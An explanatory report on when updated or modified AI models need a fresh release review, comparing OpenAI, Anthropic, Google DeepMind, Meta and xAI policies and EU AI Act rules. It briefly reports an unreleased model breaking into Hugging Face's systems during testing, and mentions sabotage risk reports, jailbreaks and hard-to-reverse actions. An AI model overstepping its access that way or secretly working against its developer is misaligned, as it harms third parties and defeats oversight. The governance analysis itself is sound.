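# When an updated AI model needs its own release review

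## What does a release review decide about a modified model?

In a release review, an AI developer tests a model, records the results and decides whether to deploy it. Large developers focus these reviews on a few extreme dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, covers threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

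Many releases are modified models, which a developer makes by training, compressing or otherwise altering a model it already has. Some differ from their predecessor mainly in speed or price, and others can do things the predecessor could not. The developer has to decide how much testing to do before it knows for certain which kind it has built.

A trigger is the condition that sends a modified model to a release review, and a release gate is a rule that forbids deployment until stated conditions hold. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes an early version of a release gate, in which developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and are prepared to pause if those safeguards are missing. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a capable model can do, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits and security.

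### How one model becomes many

A model family begins with a base model, which the developer trains in a long initial run on very large amounts of text and other data. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Everything done to the model after that run is called post-training, and it turns the base model into something people can use. To make further models, the developer may post-train the base model differently, continue from a version already on sale, or use a large model to help make a small one. The resulting models usually share a family name and have different version numbers.

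Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, typically on a smaller, more selective dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer provides requests paired with good answers and adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. The developer can adjust every weight, or leave the original weights unchanged and train only small added matrices, a method called low-rank adaptation that takes less computing power. Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers. The model makes attempts, a reward signal scores them, and training reinforces whatever scored well. The signal may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. OpenAI says advances in reasoning have unlocked new capabilities with less training than the older approach needed, and that this is one reason it now deploys models more often.

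Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs or internal representations of a stronger "teacher". The student typically improves but remains weaker than the teacher, so whether the result counts as a gain depends on which model it is compared with. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes a model cheaper to run. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) expect quantisation, pruning (removing parts of the network) and unlearning (removing particular knowledge) to lower performance if they change it at all. They also point out that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one, which matters for safety reviews.

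New tools are a more awkward case because the weights can stay unchanged. The harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a task. A better harness may let an old model finish work that it previously could not. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, this is a different system built around the same model, not a modified model. That distinction will not matter to someone who wants to misuse the system. Other changes are harmless because they cannot affect behaviour, such as a new file format for the weights or faster chips that produce identical outputs.

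### The steps of a review

The review starts with tests of dangerous ability. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a biology test however much it knows, so developers use prompts, tools or fine-tuning to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available harness, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later extract. Anthropic tests several snapshots taken during training and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend that led up to it, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Developers also test propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

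The review then compares the model's abilities with capability thresholds, the stated levels of dangerous ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical." In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. No test measures either level directly, so OpenAI runs automated tests of related skills and decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. It sends the results in a Capabilities Report to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive," which may involve expert attackers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

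The evidence often doesn't settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which was then unreleased. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, states that OpenAI has, as a precaution, treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

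If a model has crossed a threshold, the reviewers examine its safeguards. OpenAI's Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. This step can take the developer much less effort for a modified model, because OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those already in place. In the Opus 5 review, for example, Anthropic kept the chemical and biological protections it had applied to the previous version, Opus 4.8. For cybersecurity, it reused the safeguards of a different model, Claude Fable 5, but relaxed one restriction so that Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code at every level of access.

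At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Leadership may also act without the group. This account is based on the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI also no longer leaves review until the end of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before public release.

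Finally, the developer publishes a system card, which describes the model's safety tests and the developer's reasons for releasing it. Anthropic issues one with each model, and on a separate schedule it publishes a Risk Report covering all its models together. If a new model changes the overall assessment in the latest Risk Report, its system card has to explain how.

Much of a modified model's review is an argument about how it differs from models already reviewed. The obvious starting point is the reviewed baseline, the last version in the family that had a full release review. Anthropic's argument for Opus 5 drew on a wider set of models. The company had already judged the alignment risk of Fable 5 (roughly, the risk that the model itself acts against human intentions) to be very low. It gave Opus 5 the same rating because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new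 concerning alignment properties. This reasoning saves work, but it is only as sound as the earlier review of Fable 5. On cyber tests, Opus 5 was stronger than Opus 4.8 and weaker than Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model, so whether its results show an increase depends on which of the two it is compared with.

### Full review, short check or no new review

A developer can give an update a full review, a short check or no new review. A full review covers all the steps above. A short check uses fewer tests and aims only to find out whether the model has changed enough from its baseline to reopen the earlier conclusions. OpenAI provides for "light touch evaluations" of this kind and lists the release of an updated model as one possible occasion for them. With no new review, the developer relies entirely on the baseline's report, which is easy to defend for a change of file format but harder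 to defend for any change to the weights.

For a model that does not push the frontier of capability, Anthropic may leave out the most laborious investigations, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The company considers this work unlikely to change the risk assessment. A release with a long system card may therefore have had a lighter review than the card's length suggests.

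Version numbers don't reliably show which of these outcomes an update needs, because they are commercial labels with no fixed relation to the amount of training or its results. A developer can release the product of a long training run as a "point" update. Claude Opus 5 carried a whole number but was not more capable overall than a model Anthropic already sold. Two months later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls "a major step up from Opus 5". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model matched or exceeded both Opus 5 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation reported. A policy of full reviews for whole numbers and short checks for decimals would have put more effort into Opus 5, although Opus 5.5 needed it more.

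Version numbers are also a poor guide to differences within a model family. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) places Sonnet 5 close to Opus 4.8 in performance, but much below the company's Opus models of the time in cybersecurity. One model can also have more than one name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports safety testing on the single model underlying both products. Testing the shared model makes sense for assessing capabilities, but each product still needs its own check of safeguards.

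### Two ways to get it wrong

A developer can skip a review that an update needed, or repeat one that it did not need.

If a developer skips the review of a stronger model, that model runs behind safeguards chosen for a weaker one. In the Opus 5.5 review, Anthropic temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, in response to the model's capabilities. It would have had much less reason to do so if it had treated the release as a minor version and skipped the review. The same review found that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled conversations about surveillance and influence operations worse. Releasing a model without a review can also be hard to undo. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that the public has downloaded.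 Errors can also accumulate. If each small update relies on the verdict on the one before, the model in use may end up far from the last one reviewed, even though each change looked small.

An unnecessary review uses money, computation and expert time, and it delays the release. The delay can also be bad for safety. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 much less likely than its recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse, so a needless month of testing would have kept customers on models more likely to take them. Frequent releases multiply these losses. Anthropic alone released Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026, followed by Opus 5, the 5.1 pair and Opus 5.5. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the release of the 5.2 pair to 9 November. Even this incomplete list averages about one release a month.

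The two costs are very unequal. A hypothetical $10 million review that might prevent $100 billion in harm is worth its price if its chance of preventing that harm is above one in ten thousand, and $100 billion is below OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. This doesn't justify reviewing everything, because the real chance may be far lower for a compressed copy of a weak model, and nobody can measure probabilities this small. Skilled reviewers are also scarce, so reviewing a harmless update may take time away from reviewing a dangerous one. But the difference in costs does favour review when a developer is honestly unsure.

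### What a trigger could rest on

A trigger for a full review has to use something the developer can observe before committing to that review. One option is the change itself, meaning the method, data, money or computation that went into the update, or the share of the weights it altered. Effective compute is a refined measure of this kind, which adjusts the amount of training computation for better algorithms so that models trained by different methods can be compared. The other option is capability, meaning how the new version performs in tests compared with the baseline or a threshold. Company policies and the law use both.

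Pacchiardi and colleagues, who wrote for the European Commission's research centre on when an altered model should count as a new one, treat measures of the alteration as proxies for a change in behaviour. Such measures are generally faster and cheaper than extensive testing, but experiments must first establish how well they predict the model's behaviour. This may vary by training method, since the same amount of computation changes a model more with some methods than with others. Whether the alteration or the behaviour is measured, they see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, and they leave the threshold to policy.

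The two grounds often lead to the same decision. They lead to different ones when a long training run refreshes a model's knowledge but adds little dangerous ability, or when a new harness adds considerable ability without any training. The information needed to apply them may also be missing. A rule about the change requires a reliable record of how the model was made, which the developer has but outsiders usually lack. A rule about capability requires test results before anyone has decided how much to test. A short check can supply some of these results, but only for the abilities it measures.

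## Which updates do developers' own policies send to review?

A developer has to decide whether its policy covers a modified model before anyone compares the model with a capability threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each began with a rule about the amount of training, and each later dropped it. The rules that replaced it rely much more on each company's own estimate of what the new version can do.

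### OpenAI: a plausible chance of crossing a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to repeating its evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI removed the compute figure in April 2025. The framework now covers a deployment, whether new or updated, if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks at that level. OpenAI does not quantify "plausible". A one-in-ten-thousand chance would justify the hypothetical $10 million review described earlier, but few people would call it plausible.

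OpenAI gives four examples of deployments within the rule:

- every frontier model, such as o1 or o3, that it plans to release externally;
- any agentic system (one that acts over many steps, usually with tools) that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it;
- a significant change in the conditions of deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights, when the old reports no longer reasonably apply;
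- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The rule covers deployments, so it can apply to a model whose weights have not changed. For most modified models, though, the relevant wording is about incremental updates and distilled models. OpenAI qualifies this wording in a footnote: a model that it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from one below High capability will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

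The footnote does not exempt descendants of a model at High or above, but many of those can still avoid review because the parent's Safeguards Report already deals with the risks of High capability. Suppose OpenAI fine-tunes a model that it rates High for cybersecurity and below High for everything else. The new version needs a review if it might plausibly reach Critical in cybersecurity or High in biology. If it only becomes better at cyberattacks within the High band, the general test does not require a review, although OpenAI could still require one by classing the new version as a frontier model. The High band is wide, ranging from models that can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets to models that fall just short of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

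The wording on incremental updates is also circular. OpenAI runs its automated evaluations on every covered model, but an incremental update is covered only if its capability has risen unexpectedly, and the evaluations are the surest way to find that out. General benchmarks make this less of a problem in practice, because developers run them on nearly everything they sell. They would reveal a large jump in programming ability, but might miss a narrower gain, such as in troubleshooting laboratory work. A team that had predicted a large gain could also argue that the gain was not unexpected. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, but a team that has noticed no increase will have no reason to consult it.

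An incident in July 2026 showed how this kind of reasoning can fail. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The decision not to monitor was separate from any decision about release, but it had the same flaw. OpenAI reserved monitoring for models it believed to be strong, so it was slower to learn that it had underestimated this one.

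OpenAI now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning on models at or above the capability of Sol, an earlier model. Constantin puts the extra computation at roughly 20%. A threshold based on a named model is easier to apply than a phrase like "unexpectedly significant". Someone still has to estimate whether a model in training has reached Sol's capability, but others can check that estimate against a fixed reference point.

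OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a second rule, for models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI undertakes to update its published risk report if something materially undermines the grounds for calling the risk acceptable, such as further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, which could catch gains that no one noticed earlier. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases a stronger model every few weeks could use that last exception repeatedly, although each new model would have its own report.

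### Has OpenAI replaced the rule?

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds described in its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity.

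OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra seems to have reached that rating before the update. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the rating under the existing framework. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 5 November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical under its safety framework, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. No new version of the framework appears to have come out by 18 November.

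The rewrite could draw on the staged safety reviews that OpenAI described in its November post. If OpenAI applied them to every modified model, the circularity would largely disappear, because a change of stage would trigger a review regardless of what anyone expected it to find. But the post is about frontier models, so OpenAI would still have to decide which updates count as frontier.

### Anthropic: from multiples of compute to periodic reports

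Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic meant its evaluations to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. If they did, a retest after a fourfold increase would come before the model reached that level.

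The design didn't hold up well. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It had also finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay had allowed better elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

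By May 2025 the rule had two stages, set out in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). A preliminary assessment established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard in either of two ways:

- it was notably more capable on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as a factor of four or more in effective compute;
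- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Otherwise, Anthropic did not have to do further testing.

The best feature of this rule was that it compared each update with the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment, which prevents small steps from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a developer releases three updates after such an assessment, each multiplying effective compute by 1.7. Each update is well below the fourfold threshold when compared only with the model just before it. But the cumulative increases since the assessment are factors of 1.7, 2.9 and 4.9, so the third update triggers a review. OpenAI's wording on "incremental updates" does not address this kind of accumulation.

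The time limit was cruder. Anthropic used elapsed time because it had no good measure of how much fine-tuning adds to a model. Six months of light adjustment therefore counted the same as six months of intensive reinforcement learning, and a developer that learned to make the same gains in two months would not have triggered the rule any sooner. The other criterion referred to test performance but set its limit in units of compute. That works only if test performance can be converted into compute, which is discussed in a later section.

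Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced most of this. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic now publishes joint Risk Reports every three to six months. Reporting on the models together is useful because several modest updates may raise the total risk even if none of them stands out. But it also causes delay, since at about one release a month, three to six models could appear between reports.

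The treatment of models released between reports therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic writes in its summary that version 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective on 26 May, "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models". Version 3.4 (2026) followed on 8 July. Anthropic must explain any change to its overall assessment in a new model's system card, which helps to fill the gap between reports, but only tests can show whether there has been a change. The circularity affects Anthropic less than OpenAI, because Anthropic tests each new model for its system card anyway.

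### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's policy changed in a similar way. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three companies had chosen factors of two, four and six for much the same purpose, which suggests that the figures were rough precautions rather than measurements of where danger begins. Under the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind assesses risk when it first deploys a new frontier model externally, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Of the five companies' rules, this one deals most directly with updates. Deciding whether an increase is "material" still takes judgement, but unlike OpenAI's "unexpectedly significant" standard, it does not depend on what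 anyone had predicted.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time. Under such a rule, coverage depends on the updated model's capabilities relative to the frontier, regardless of its ancestry or the length of the training run. Even a small fine-tuning run could bring an update within the framework if it brought the model to the frontier. But a model could become considerably more dangerous than its predecessor and still fall outside the rule because competitors had advanced faster.

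In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI committed to deploying systems that answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and that lie less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A developer can apply such limits to any update without choosing a baseline or estimating a gain in capability. But these limits cover only refusals and honesty, so a new version could meet them while becoming far more capable, and its safeguards would then have to prevent much more harm.

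Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the version of each rule.

| Company and version | Trigger for a modified model | Ground | Who resolves doubt | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report covers | Expected capability and conditions of deployment | Safety Advisory Group | Results and reasons for "major deployments" |
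| Anthropic, version 3 series, 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, and an explanation between reports if a model changes the overall assessment | Time and change in overall risk | Anthropic, with possible outside review of Risk Reports | A system card for each model, and Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Capability compared with the earlier version | Internal safety councils | Model cards, with fuller safety reports for some models |
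| Meta, February 2025 | Ability that matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Capability compared with the industry | Senior leadership | Model cards and research papers |
| xAI, August 2025 | Deployment, subject to fixed limits on test behaviour | Behaviour with safeguards in place | Staff responsible for each risk | Model cards |

### GPT-4.1: an exempt model with no report

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI published the current version of its Preparedness Framework the next day. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release, so whether the promise covered a model depended on whether OpenAI classified it as frontier.

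GPT-4.1 was a large improvement on GPT-4o, which it was meant to replace for many tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while GPT-4o solved 33.2%. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, compared it with o3 instead. He said GPT-4.1 introduced no new kinds of input or interaction and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so its safety considerations, though substantial, differed from those of a frontier model.

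This argument is reasonable for the most severe risks. If o3 is already available and its review found its risks acceptable, a weaker model is unlikely to enable a catastrophe that o3 could not. But OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company could have checked the comparison on the day GPT-4.1 was released. The comparison also doesn't cover the new model's own safeguards, and a model weaker than o3 can still be easier to misuse.

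Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing, although companies publish them voluntarily. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that the performance gains made a report more important. In May, OpenAI partly addressed these concerns by opening a public web page with some safety test results for its models, but the page did not replace the reasoning in a system card.

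### Opus 4.1: an exempt model that Anthropic tested anyway

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, about eleven weeks after Opus 4. In the system card, it quoted its own rule and concluded that the new model met neither criterion for requiring further testing, because the gain in effective compute over Opus 4 was less than fourfold and six months of fine-tuning had not accumulated. Anthropic voluntarily ran a set of evaluations, published the results in an addendum to the Opus 4 card, and kept the stricter safeguards it had already applied to Opus 4.

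OpenAI and Anthropic each decided that an update did not need a full review, but only Anthropic gave outsiders enough information to examine the decision. The Opus 4.1 addendum gave the trigger for a full review, the baseline and the reason for the exemption. OpenAI exempted GPT-4.1 on the basis of a word it had not defined. For an update near the threshold for full review, what a developer does with exempt models may matter more than exactly where it sets the threshold.

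The case is less useful as evidence that the fourfold rule worked. Anthropic's voluntary tests found nothing that called for stronger safeguards, as one would hope after a small update. A real test of the rule would need an update, or a series of updates, that fell below the limit but turned out to be dangerous.

### Opus 4.6: a promise tied to a named model

Anthropic's policy also had a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would then have to explain the main risks of a model pursuing misaligned goals and how it had reduced them. With Opus 4.5, the company found it increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic later said that doing so required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

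Anthropic therefore promised a simpler trigger. It would write a sabotage risk report, which analyzes how a model might secretly work against its developer, for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. In February 2026 it judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but it published a sabotage report anyway.

The new trigger has two strengths. A developer can usually establish whether one model is stronger than another more easily than whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, because it can give both models the same tests. And because Opus 4.5 stays the reference point, a series of small improvements will eventually trigger a report. The weakness is the word "clearly". Anthropic named no test or margin, so it is unclear whether a model that was much better at programming but level with Opus 4.5 in everything else would count. This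 ambiguity didn't matter for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic accepted that the promise applied. Two weeks after the report came out, version 3.0 replaced the model-by-model rule with Risk Reports on all the company's models.

### Critics' objections and the companies' replies

Many critics think the rules give too much discretion to the companies that wrote them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by ailabwatch, called OpenAI's April 2025 framework clearly better than the old one but "underspecified". It objected in particular that the passages on safeguards do not say how sure OpenAI must be that they work, and concluded that the document is not much of a commitment. The scope rule also does not state what counts as "plausible" or "significant", so an outsider would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken it.

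OpenAI says it takes a flexible approach because of the pace of its releases. It wants evaluations it can run quickly and at scale, with occasional deeper studies to check them. This is a good reason not to give every update the most intensive tests, but a weaker reason to leave some updates untested, because automated evaluations take relatively little time and effort. OpenAI could run them on every modified model and use its judgement only to interpret the results.

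The dangers a developer chooses to track also limit which updates trigger a review. OpenAI used to track persuasion as a severe risk, with a Critical level for a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. It dropped the category in April 2025, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). An update that made a model far more persuasive, but no more dangerous in biology, cybersecurity or AI research, would no longer reach any threshold.

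OpenAI replied that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It also pointed to its ban on using its products for political manipulation. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society has to respond too, but argued that OpenAI should still track the risk. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. OpenAI is therefore still unlikely to hold back an update because of manipulation risks.

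Anthropic's critics have focused on its freedom to assess its own work and change the rules. GovAI objects that Risk Reports rely largely on the company's own account. Anthropic has partly addressed this. Since version 3.2 of its policy, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the shareholders that helps choose the board, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. This is a real check on the reports, but an outside reviewer who disagreed with Anthropic about a modified model would usually do so after customers already had it.

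The February 2026 rewrite also caused a dispute over whether the earlier versions had been binding. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had described it as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it presented the rewrite as a response to what it had learned in more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026).

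Both accounts can be true. The sixfold buffer rested on predictions that nobody could make with confidence, and keeping it would have meant pretending otherwise. But a trigger doesn't much constrain a developer that can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic at least publishes each version with a summary of the changes, and it disclosed the three-day delay and the untested buffer itself. People outside the company can therefore see when a rule has changed, though they can't prevent the change.

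## When does the law treat a modified model as new?

Laws in the EU and California also cover modified models. Under EU law, whether a modified model counts as new depends heavily on who modified it. A developer that updates its own model does not create a new one, however much the model improves. Another company that modifies the same model can become responsible for it as a new model, but normally only if the modification uses a very large amount of computation.

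### The EU: one model for its whole life

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has it developed, and sells or releases it under its own name. Providers have heavier duties for models "with systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps).

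The Act does not state when a modification produces a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give its interpretation. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission found that distillation, quantisation and the merging of weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, so it chose a broad definition. A model's life begins with the large initial training run, and anything the provider later does to it, before or after release, is part of the same model. Work that another firm does on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the draft with the final text and notes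 that the final version applies the compute test for new models only to companies other than the provider.

Read literally, this means EU law treats every version a developer builds on one base model as the same model, even if the latest is far more capable than the first. The provider must still keep its technical documentation up to date. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk continuously, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. A developer therefore gains little by arguing that an update is not a new model.

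Later training also adds to the model's running total of computation. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, and then adds two rounds of reinforcement learning that use 6 × 10²³ each. The total is now 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The law still treats it as the same model, but the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it.

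A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission agrees, the heavier duties no longer apply, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. An update that made the model one of the most advanced would presumably be such a change, even if it took little computation.

This scheme handles distillation badly because a developer doesn't have to count the teacher's training toward the student's total. The developer must count the computation the teacher uses to generate training data that isn't public, including data that is thrown away. If the teacher generates 100 answers and the developer trains the student on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. But this is usually small compared with the computation used to train the teacher, so a student could acquire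 much of a large model's ability and stay below the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact.

### The one-third rule for other companies

The European Commission calls a company that alters someone else's model a downstream modifier. In principle, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. To make this easier to apply, the Commission added a numerical test, which a modification meets if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

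For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A company that fine-tunes this model with 6 × 10²³ operations has used 2% of the original amount and would need almost 17 times as many to reach the threshold. The result under this test is the same whether the company taught the model to draft insurance letters or removed its refusals and trained it on virology.

A modifier may not know how much computation the original model took, since developers often keep this secret. If it can't estimate the figure either, the fallback threshold is a third of 10²⁵ (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. In this example, the fallback threshold is a third of the true one, but the fine-tune still uses less than a fifth of the fallback amount.

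The Commission set the limit as a share of the original model's training computation because training on a given amount of data takes more computation in a larger model. A fixed limit would cover modest changes to large models but not drastic changes to small ones. But a share also lets modifiers use the most computation on the largest models. In the example, another company can add up to 10²⁵ operations without becoming a provider. A developer can use that same amount on an entire model before the Act presumes systemic risk.

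The Commission argues that a modification above the one-third threshold will probably change the model significantly, and that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the resulting change in systemic risk. This is a good reason to make the modifier responsible above the threshold, but a much weaker reason to exempt those who make smaller modifications. Exempting them assumes that the original provider can foresee what smaller modifications will do, which is a lot to expect of a developer that has published its weights for anyone to alter.

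The Commission acknowledges that training computation is an imperfect proxy for capabilities and that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

It is less clear how firm the one-third threshold is. The guidelines call it an "indicative criterion" and require a case-by-case assessment, so the European Commission could in principle pursue a company whose fine-tune used only 2% of the original computation but made the model much more dangerous. The Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computation. A company that had relied on this page could reasonably complain if the Commission then pursued it over a smaller modification.

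The guidelines also leave two practical problems partly unresolved. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, it may be unclear which of them has modified it. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, which would often leave the developer responsible. And the guidelines give no rule for adding up modifications by different companies, so several companies could each modify a model in turn and together change it a great deal without any of them crossing the threshold.

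A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, the Commission presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet all the risk assessment duties.

### What the Code of Practice requires after an update

The original provider can find the practical detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Other providers must show in other ways that they comply with the law, and they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications.

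The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report describes the model, its risks and the reasons for considering those risks acceptable. The signatory must revise the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that those reasons no longer hold, which matches OpenAI's undertaking in its Frontier Governance Framework. The chapter's examples include further post-training, access to more tools and greater use of computation when the model runs. A new harness can therefore require a revision even if the weights are unchanged. Serious incidents and evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate can also require one.

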